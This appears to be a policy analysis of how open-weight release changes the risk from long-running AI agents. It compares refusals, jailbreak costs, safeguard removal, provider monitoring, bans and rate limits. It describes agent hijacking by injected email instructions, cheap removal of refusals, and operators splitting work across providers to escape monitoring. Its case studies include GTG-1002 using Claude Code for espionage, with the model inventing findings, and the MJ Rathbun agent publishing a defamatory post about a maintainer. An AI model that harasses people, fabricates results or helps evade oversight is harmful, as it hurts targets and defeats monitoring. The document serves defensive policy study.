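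Fasano and colleagues also write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, cite the same release as an example of caution. They write that selected security partners tested the model first, then customers got access through the API, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Both accounts can be true, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the published model more likely to refuse.

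These comparisons are limited as evidence about openness. CAISI and Fasano and colleagues compared an open model without filters to closed models with them. People would run the models that way, but the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the filters and how much from Z.ai putting less effort into training. If training explains most of it, a more careful developer could publish an open-weight model that refuses about as often as Claude does, at least until someone modifies it. The tasks were also bounded, since an attack on a browser is finished once it works, so they don't show what models do with a harmless goal that never ends.

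Closed models also refuse less in practice than some of these results suggest. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and none of the flags stopped the hacker for long. Uren argues that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look alike unless the provider knows the user's intent, but he doesn't take the case as proof that safeguards are useless.

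Both models are older than the ones SaferAI and CAISI tested, and Anthropic's filters have probably become stricter since. But the case shows why benchmark refusal rates don't translate directly into harm prevented. A benchmark measures how often a model refuses tasks that the testers already know are harmful, while a real provider doesn't know in advance which tasks are harmful.

### Refusals that an operator wants to keep

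Agents also need to refuse people other than their operators. An agent that reads email may open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the operator's files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it.

CAISI tested this with a simulated workspace of email, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

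An operator who wants to harass somebody has a reason to remove the model's refusal to harass, but almost no operator wants an agent that obeys strangers. Publishing the weights therefore shouldn't do much to weaken an agent's resistance to strangers' instructions, although operators who run weaker open models will be easier targets. Anyone counting refusals as a safeguard should separate refusals of the operator's requests from refusals of strangers' requests.

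### Removing and repairing safeguards

People can cheaply remove the trained refusals from open-weight models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

Most operators wouldn't even have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can alter a model once and republish it for ordinary users, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models already exist in versions modified to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that operators can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they train it further for a harmless purpose. A published model's refusal rate therefore holds for hobbyists who use the model as released, but it is a poor guide to what a determined operator can do. CAISI accordingly treats its own results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

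Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. The most durable approach seems to be keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore knowledge that the model never learned. This seems to work best for whole areas of science, such as parts of biology. Casper and colleagues find that it works less well for general tendencies, including the tendency to refuse. It also seems unlikely to help with an agent that harasses people, because such an agent needs to search the web and write fluently, and a model that could do neither would be useless to everyone else.

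Attackers have also got past the safeguards of closed models, including two of the four that the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models under the same conditions, covering chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one. The cost was under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that this doesn't certify either model as secure, because FAR.AI tested only a sample of attacks and an expert might do better.

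The two weaker results put closed models in roughly the same price range as open ones, or below it. This undermines the simple view that closed models refuse and open ones don't. The difference is that a closed provider can repair its safeguard afterwards. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defense that other companies already use.

Repairing a filter is particularly useful against agents, because they keep sending requests to the provider. If the filter misses a harassment goal in March, the repaired version can catch it in April, and the agent then has to find another model or stop.

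### Harassment and the endless business

Suppose an operator gives an agent a woman's name and the goal "Keep making this woman's life miserable". The goal is open-ended because no amount of misery would complete it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban harassment, which clearly includes this goal. A filter could recognize the harmful intent in the wording, and a well-trained model would probably refuse even without a filter.

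Releasing a model's weights removes nearly all protection against harmful goals. When operators run the model themselves, its trained tendency to refuse may be the only safeguard left, and they can replace the model with an altered copy.

How much harm an open release adds depends on how reliably closed providers refuse harmful goals. Suppose 100 operators each want to run an agent with such a goal for 100 days, and every closed provider would refuse the same 80 of them. An open release then adds up to 8,000 agent-days. If one closed provider has poor safeguards and would refuse only 30 of them, the other 50 can use that provider, so the release adds at most 3,000. For operators willing to switch providers, the relevant refusal rate is that of the most permissive model they can reach. If the provider with poor safeguards fixes them and refuses all 80, the release again adds up to 8,000.

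The figure of 80 assumes that operators state their goals honestly. The case of Uren's hacker suggests that many wouldn't, and a provider that sees only routine research and writing may not realize that it all targets one person. An agent can also attack someone without being told to. MJ Rathbun, the agent that defamed an open-source developer, was supposed to be contributing to scientific software, so no filter on goals would have caught it at the start.

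Now suppose the goal is "Grow this online shop as much as you can". Felix, the OpenClaw agent with a revenue target of $1 million, had a similar goal. None of the three policies forbids it, a filter would have nothing to block, and a model that declined would be annoying. Closed providers would refuse almost none of 100 such operators at the start. An open release would therefore add almost no agents by avoiding these refusals, though it may add them in other ways, such as by making them cheaper to run.

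Refusals could still matter later. An agent trying to grow a shop has reasons to write fake reviews, send spam, pose as a satisfied customer or break the rules of the marketplace it sells on. Anthropic bans all of these, and Claude might decline to write a review if the request made clear that it was fake. A modified open model would write it. The risk that openness adds to the endless business therefore lies mainly in steps that a model or filter can recognize as wrong. CAISI's results suggest that models recognize such steps much less reliably when nobody labels them. Some harm may also break no rule. For example, an agent that fills a marketplace with 50,000 mediocre products could be a serious nuisance without making any single request that a closed provider would obviously have refused.

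Even a correct refusal stops only the current step. If Claude declines to write the fake review, the OpenClaw agent can note the failure in its memory file and try discounts instead, which is a good outcome. It can also ask for the review again in different words half an hour later. The model will have no record of its earlier refusal, but the provider may, and forty refused requests for fake reviews from one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one.

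## Watching an agent and closing its account

A provider that notices forty refused requests for fake reviews from one account can investigate the account's other activity and close it. This may be the most useful restraint a closed provider has on an agent that runs for months, because the provider doesn't have to recognize a dangerous goal on the first day. Its value depends on how long the provider takes to notice the misuse and how quickly a banned operator comes back.

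### What a provider can and can't see

The provider sees the instructions, memories and tool results in an agent's requests. It also knows which account sent each request, when and from what internet address, and how the customer pays.

Those details can be revealing even if nobody reads the conversation. Requests that arrive every half hour, day and night, probably come from a timer. A batch of new accounts that share a proxy (a machine that passes on traffic and hides its origin) probably belongs to one operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy but mostly worked mainland Chinese office hours. They also typed in the mainland's simplified characters instead of the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong.

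The operator's purpose is harder to see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 fictional people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users, though the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single conversation showed how the studio charged its users or what it had told them, so a filter that read one conversation at a time had little to flag.

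The studio gave other companies' models separate jobs, such as suggesting replies for paid human workers and making profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business. Splitting work this way is common, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) already noted that the company was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several models.

A provider may not know who its customer is. Resellers buy access and pass on requests from many people through one account. Some customers use a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't keep the text of their requests. The provider also can't follow the model's output after sending it. Anthropic can see someone drafting fake news, for example, but has to search the public internet to find out whether anybody read it.

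### From a warning to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles suspected misuse. Automated tools, staff or outsiders flag activity, and investigators review it and try to work out who is behind it. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses what it has learned to improve its filters, and sometimes passes the information to governments or other companies.

The first warning can come from many sources. In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible, and the investigation uncovered a platform that resold access to researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. In another case, a tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that mass-produced political posts. Such tips help because each company sees only the activity on its own services,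 though they only partly fill that gap.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of a single investigation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

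The hackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a scaffold that split each attack into small technical jobs. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings.

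Each small job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This supports the idea that an agent becomes easier to catch the longer it runs, but GTG-1002 was also conspicuous because it sustained several operations per second at its peak. An agent that runs twice an hour to write one nasty comment would stand out much less.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organizations. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so the attackers' total time on Claude is unknown. Even ten days is a long time compared with a modern intrusion. In one of the 2026 cases, a criminal using Claude went from a stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring at this speed can protect later victims, but it will usually be too late to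 protect the first one.

Two of the newer cases suggest how long misuse can last. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen Anthropic key for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist, also using stolen keys, ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. If those durations were typical, the daily chance of detection would be about 3% to 5%. But Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, and they can't include agents it never caught.

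The companies' threat reports don't contain the numbers that would settle the question. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives neither a total for bans nor a typical time to detection. OpenAI tends to count groups of accounts, and says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more "clusters" from China but doesn't give the number of accounts in them. In August, OpenAI banned another cluster for spreading pro-Kremlin material (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). These counts show that bans happen regularly, but not what share of harmful agents the companies miss.

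### What a ban leaves behind

A ban leaves the agent's scaffold, memory files and schedule intact, so an OpenClaw agent with a new key can continue from its last saved note. In GTG-1002's scaffold, Claude similarly kept text files of the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, which let the hackers resume after an interruption or hand the work to someone else. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams, which closing Claude accounts could not undo.

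Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of its bans in its 2026 cases:

| Case | What Anthropic closed | What the ban didn't end |
|---|---|---|
| Platform reselling Claude to virologists | All the accounts it had linked to the platform | The operator was back within days, and soon had subscriptions under new identities |
| Automated fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts that one person had used in rotation | Anthropic expects the operator to try again |
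| Alibaba's copying of Claude's reasoning to train its own models | A pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | The group's accounts | The group had already built simulation software that works offline |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | One consultant's account | The finished system runs on local models |

The Mali case comes closest to showing what changes when an operator runs its own model. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform uses a model on the agency's own machines to write reports on people. Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude for further design work, but it couldn't switch off the platform. However, the consultant did most of the engineering with Claude, a closed model, so the platform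 might still have been built without open-weight models, but a provider could then have cut it off.

An open release adds less marginal risk when banned operators can return to the closed API. Suppose a provider catches an agent and closes its account after every ten days of activity, and the operator needs three days to set up a new one. Over 100 days, the agent still runs for 79. Switching to an equally good open model that runs without interruption would add 21 agent-days. If the first ban kept the operator out for good, the open model would add 90.

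Open release therefore gives up more protection when banned users would find it harder to return to a closed API. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It also builds filters based on how banned users behaved, so a new account that reuses the same prompts may soon be caught. An attacker with stolen API keys can avoid the identity check because the accounts belong to real customers. The hacktivist's software rotated between several stolen keys, which mixed the attack with the owners' ordinary traffic.

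### The case of MJ Rathbun

All these operators acted deliberately. The best-known case of an open-ended agent causing harm that its operator apparently hadn't planned is MJ Rathbun, in February 2026.

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. An account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the code-sharing site, submitted a small performance improvement that was clearly the work of an AI, according to Willison (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh declined it under a policy that requires human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*.

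The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about the developer. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. The post was about 1,100 words long and got some facts wrong. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

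The operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh published their account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its standing goal was to find bugs in open-source science projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to manage its own reminders and blog frequently about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator's usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me".

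The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that this wording is tame and shows no sign of a jailbreak. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of the wording itself. The operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

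Nobody can be sure that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the probability at 75%, with 20% for an operator who directed or approved the attack and 5% for a human posing as an AI. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which he charted in an earlier post on The Shamblog. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did the work, but it doesn't rule out that the operator messaged the agent just before the attack.

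The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. The operator said the only correction during the controversy was "you should act more professional".

Several safeguards could have changed the outcome. The model that wrote the post could have refused, but it evidently didn't. The company running that model could have noticed the request. The operator told Shambaugh about switching between models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture. This would have made the agent's history harder to follow, but at least one company must have received the request that produced the attack, with enough background to write it.

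That company might have recognized the step as harassment, but people often ask models for help with angry blog posts, and this was a single post by an agent that otherwise fixed bugs. An investigation as long as the one into GTG-1002 would have ended after the operator came forward. A quicker ban might have cut short the remaining six days, but only if the other providers had also acted.

Shambaugh couldn't easily have asked for a ban either, because he couldn't see on GitHub which companies' models the agent was using. But GitHub could have silenced the agent, whichever model it used, by suspending its account, because its code, comments and blog posts all went through that account.

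The operator had the most control. An approval setting for public posts would have shown a person the attack before the agent posted it. Setting an expiry date or switching the agent off would have ended its six days of activity.

Nothing MJ Rathbun did required open weights. Some of the models may have been open-weight, but the operator said they came from providers. Each provider could have refused service, and none is known to have done so. The case is therefore part of the baseline, as an example of what already happens when companies can watch an agent but either don't notice or don't act.

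The operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, leaving its internals "unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, but he has no logs of what happened outside it. If the model providers kept the agent's requests, those records could still show whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator had run the model themselves, deleting the machine would have destroyed that evidence too.

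### Mistaken bans and privacy

Closer monitoring would catch more agents like MJ Rathbun, but it would also flag more harmless ones. Suppose a provider serves 100,000 harmless agents and 100 harmful ones, and each day its detector flags 5% of the harmful agents and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. On the first day it flags 5 harmful agents and 100 harmless ones, so an automatic ban would be wrong about 95% of the time. A longer run gives the provider more chances to catch a harmful agent, but if each day brought a fresh chance of a mistake, the detector would also flag nearly 10% of the harmless agents at least once over 100 days.

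These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic already had reason to worry about this group.

Having people review each case before a ban reduces mistakes, but harmful agents keep running during the review. How fast a provider should act depends on what the agent is doing. It makes sense to immediately suspend an agent that is breaking into a hospital's network, and apologize later if the suspension was a mistake. If an agent is writing rude blog posts, the provider can probably leave it running until a person has reviewed the case.

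If a provider wrongly bans an operator, the operator's agent may stop halfway through a customer's order, and winning an appeal a week later doesn't undo that. OpenClaw users can at least switch to another model. Providers have also cut off OpenClaw users because of capacity limits rather than misuse.

Even a justified ban can affect people who did nothing wrong. When a provider revokes a stolen key, the customer who owns it loses service. Anthropic also bans every account it can link to a weapons project. It linked nine accounts to a Russian team building a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic would presumably answer that leaving those eight open would have given the team an easy way to continue.

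Filters can also hinder victims. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to look into his own case, they often ended the conversation on safety grounds. He attributed this to caution about a sensitive subject. Some of his readers suggested instead that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. If they are right, the phrase stopped Shambaugh from investigating the agent, whether or not it ever slowed the agent down.

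All of this requires a company to keep its customers' requests and sometimes read them, which raises a privacy objection. Agents make the problem worse than chatbots do because they may send the provider a whole inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to any company's terms. Investigators can learn a lot from this material. In one of Anthropic's cases, they identified a user as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and read the reports the user wrote for a director. Few people will feel sorry for someone evading sanctions, but a lawyer or a journalist's source could reasonably worry about the same scrutiny.

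Zero-data-retention services are one concession to such worries, and the virology platform used one to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic concludes that it can't safely offer its strongest biology capabilities without keeping some data and checking who its users are. It argues that filters alone can't identify a researcher's intent when the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. It didn't name the scientists in its biology cases because it doesn't claim they meant harm and naming them could put them at risk.

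This is a reasonable answer for work on dangerous viruses. It is much less convincing for an agent that sorts a family's email, where the possible harm is small and the provider would keep a lot of private material. People in that position have a good reason to run an open-weight model themselves, because no company can then read their requests.

### When there is no provider to watch

When an operator runs the model themselves, no model provider can notice the agent, but other people still can. OpenAI reports that a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi estimated that social media companies took down almost 200 of its accounts within days. But these companies see an agent only after it has acted in public, whereas a model provider may see the planning.

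The operator also has no account to lose, so stopping the agent means reaching the operator, the machine or the services that the agent uses. Shambaugh says of his own case that self-regulation by the big AI companies won't help with open models on personal computers. He wants laws that make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. Such laws would apply to both closed and open models, but would be hard to enforce against people who deliberately hide.

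These two losses matter only to the extent that operators move to self-run models, and many haven't. People in China and Iran have gone to some trouble to reach Claude and ChatGPT from countries where the companies don't offer them, even though they could have downloaded a capable open model. OpenAI said it couldn't tell why two Chinese operations used American AI to criticize American AI. The closed models may have been better or more convenient. The operators may also not have been very afraid of a ban, in which case monitoring was doing little to deter them.

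Other operators use both closed and self-hosted models. Anthropic banned a Chinese military researcher who had used Claude to build targeting software and had connected that software to a self-hosted model. An operator can send innocent-looking work to the best closed model and run the incriminating steps on a self-hosted one, which leaves the provider with an incomplete and misleading record.

The loss of records may be the most lasting of the three. OpenAI often compares posts it finds online with text its models produced. A match can connect an anonymous account to a customer, and the lack of a match suggests the text came from somewhere else. An investigator can make that comparison for a self-run model only by obtaining the operator's logs, if the operator kept any.

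The campaign against Takaichi shows how much detection can depend on one careless user. In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned all this because the user wanted help with the writing, which DeepSeek or Qwen could also have provided.

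## Rate limits and the price of an agent that never stops

Providers limit how much each customer can use and charge for that use, which can slow an agent down even if the provider knows nothing about it. Agents that run all day are affected most. But the limits and charges mainly protect the provider's capacity and income, so an operator who pays more can usually get more usage. People with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without these limits, though the larger effect of an open release may be to make long runs cheaper.

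### How providers ration a model

Providers measure use in tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. API customers normally pay a set price per million tokens. Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee for use up to a cap. Claude's subscriptions cap use over each five-hour period and over each week.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, API customers also face caps on requests and tokens per minute and on monthly spending. Anthropic says these caps exist both to reduce misuse and to manage capacity. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million new input tokens a minute. An agent that used 100 million tokens a day would need less than 4% of that token allowance. The GTG-1002 hackers, who peaked at several operations per second, would probably have stayed within the tier's limits too.

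The spend limit matters sooner. It is $500 a month on the lowest standard tier, $1,000 on the next and $200,000 on the third, and large customers can negotiate to remove it. An agent that cost $85 a day would reach the $500 limit in six days and the $1,000 limit in twelve. Anthropic then pauses the account until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. An OpenClaw agent with a fallback model may switch to that model and keep running.

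New customers may start below the standard limits until their accounts build up some history, which Anthropic describes as a way to prevent fraud and abuse. This should also slow a banned operator who comes back under a new name. Someone who steals a small customer's API key can't spend more than that customer's cap.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A person might send a chatbot dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a programming agent can make thousands of requests, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* notes. People also stop to sleep and when they have what they wanted, but an agent with an open-ended goal keeps going.

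Each of the agent's requests also tends to be longer than the last, because the scaffold resends the conversation every time it reports the result of a tool. Suppose a turn starts with a prompt of *s* tokens, each step adds *a* tokens, and the turn takes *n* requests. The model then has to process

*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in total. With a 20,000-token prompt, 2,000 tokens added per step and 30 requests, that comes to 1.47 million. Doubling the number of requests to 60 more than triples the total, to 4.74 million. These inputs are invented but not extravagant. *SCLATE* (2026), which tested agents that learn from earlier sessions, found that typical requests to different models ranged from 38,000 to 130,000 tokens.

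Providers can reduce the cost by caching text they have already processed, so that they don't have to process it again. Anthropic charges much less for cached text and doesn't count it toward most models' input limits. But the cache only works if the scaffold arranges its prompts to suit it. The number of requests also varies between scaffolds. In *SCLATE*'s tests, the Hermes scaffold used 2.6 to 6.4 times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude Code with the same models, because it made two to four times as many requests.

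A flat fee works only if most subscribers stay well below their caps, and an agent that works through the night doesn't.

### The OpenClaw episode

Anthropic first had this problem with its own programming agent, Claude Code. In July 2025 it announced weekly caps because some subscribers were running the agent around the clock, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code*. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said one customer on a $200 plan had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage".

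In January 2026 Anthropic started blocking outside scaffolds that posed as Claude Code to use a customer's subscription. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic told customers these tools caused bugs it couldn't diagnose, while many programmers thought the real reason was cost. The new safeguards also banned some accounts by mistake, which Anthropic had to restore. Anthropic soon told outside developers, in documentation quoted by Engineer's Codex, to use API keys instead of their users' subscriptions.

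Google acted more abruptly. In February it cut off customers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its programming product. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" in a post for degrading the service, but acknowledged that some of these customers hadn't known they were breaking the rules. He said Google had limited capacity and wanted to be fair to its "actual users".

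In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's forum, one paying customer replied that Google already had usage caps and could have slowed the agents down, and that serious abusers would just open more free accounts. A cap does seem like it would have solved the capacity problem without locking anyone out. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google let everyone back in on February 27, but kept its ban on using OpenClaw through an Antigravity login and directed people to paid API keys.

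Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw on April 4. According to the email that firloop posted in *Tell HN*, outside scaffolds put "an outsized strain on our systems", and Anthropic needed to prioritize customers of its core products. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude by paying for what they used. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on advance purchases, and refunds.

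OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, suspected another motive. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open-source software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. But he also credited Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, with contributing changes that improved OpenClaw's caching, which lowered bills for people who moved to the API. Whether Anthropic was protecting its capacity or its products, it wasn't reacting to any harm the agents had done.

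Estimates of the new bills vary widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put a day of continuous running at $1,000 to $5,000, and reported an estimate of more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances in use. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* is a first-person account by a self-described demanding user who faced a bill of $25 to $50 a day and found even that unacceptable. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the cost of an ordinary assistant, since it comes from one person's actual use.

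In May Anthropic announced a compromise that would give subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on their plan, with usage charged at API rates (VentureBeat, 2026). The credit was due to start on June 15, but Anthropic withdrew it about two hours after announcing it was live (ifeng, *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了*, 2026).

The cutoff now seems to be only partly in force. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that, since the June reversal, outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". But in July, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Junaid, 2026) reported that the Pi scaffold still warned users that Anthropic would bill them per token. In October, Anthropic added API credits of $100 or $200 a month to its Max plans. Once these run out, requests stop until the next month unless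 the customer has bought more, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*.

Anthropic has also loosened its caps, raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May 13 to July 19 as a limited-time offer (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It also sells a background agent, Claude Duet, which looks through a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours. More frequent checks use up the subscriber's allowance faster, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet's Background Checks Draw on Subscribers' Plan Limits* (2026). Anthropic evidently doesn't object to agents that keep running if someone pays for their usage.

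### Where the agents went

Eight days before the April cutoff, Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for OpenClaw users who were losing their Claude subscriptions. It offers two ways to move an agent to an open-weight model. The faster way is to create a Hugging Face key, add it to OpenClaw and choose a hosted model. The guide recommends Z.ai's GLM-5. The other way is to install the free program llama.cpp and run a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. According to the guide, this second way offers privacy, no API bill and no rate limits.

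Either move takes a few commands. The guide suggests asking Claude Code to make the change, so a subscriber could have used it to switch an agent away from Claude.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many operators moved. The closest evidence is OpenRouter's ranking of the models that OpenClaw agents use through its marketplace. In May, about a month after the cutoff, Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo and MiniMax M2.7 led OpenClaw's traffic there, with more than 850 billion tokens each over the month. By early December, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page listed no Claude model in the top ten. One OpenAI model was in tenth place, with about 1.5% of the top ten's tokens. The other nine models came from StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia, all of which have published weights for some of their models.

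This is weak evidence that the cutoff drove people away. The ranking in OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it misses self-run models and anyone who buys Claude directly from Anthropic. It also counts tokens, so a few very busy agents could outweigh thousands of lightly used ones.

OpenRouter's overall traffic shifted in the same direction. According to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), closed models had about 60% of the tokens in March, and open models had about 60% by mid-June. But use of closed models also grew over those months, so much of the change could have come from new work that was worth doing only at a low price, rather than from agents leaving Claude.

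### A limit that lifts for anyone who pays

A spending cap stops an honest operator's agent as readily as a criminal's, and either operator can pay more to keep running. These limits reduce the total number of agent-days, including some harmful ones, but unlike a ban, they don't single out harmful agents. They barely constrain an operator with enough money. Steinberger reported spending $10 million on tokens in one month, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator says he spent $10M in tokens last month* (2026).

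Still, price can restrain operators who don't have much money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI let agents use up to 100 million tokens per run to attack a simulated company network. The table shows what one run cost at the developers' advertised prices, and what it would cost to repeat it every day.

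| Model | One run | One run a day for a year | Days of running for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | about $31,000 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | about $16,800 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $434 | 840 |

A hobbyist is unlikely to spend $31,000 on an agent that writes insulting blog posts, but plenty of people could spend $434. For marginal risk, someone who can't afford Claude is in the same position as someone Anthropic has refused. If 100 operators each had $1,000 for a risky agent, together they could buy about 1,200 agent-days on Opus or 84,000 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

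Openness doesn't fully explain the difference. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, and it cost more than half as much as Claude and 39 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro. A closed model at DeepSeek's price would let the same 100 operators run their agents for just as long. The extra agent-days count toward the marginal risk of an open release only if no equally cheap closed model could do the same work.

Cheap tokens matter even more for an agent whose goal is to make money, because it may be able to pay for itself. Suppose such an agent uses 100 million tokens a day to post spam that earns $10. On Opus it loses $75 a day, and its operator will presumably switch it off soon. On DeepSeek V4-Pro it makes a profit of $8.81, so the operator has a reason to leave it running and start another.

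The tests covered only cyberattacks, and models can accomplish different amounts with the same number of tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network than either version of Opus, so an agent using it might need more attempts or fail altogether. AISI partly corrects for this by comparing costs on narrower tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The cost gap between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shrinks from about 71 times to about 45 times.

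AISI also ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed from the advertised prices. The prices are from the middle of 2026, and all these models have newer competitors.

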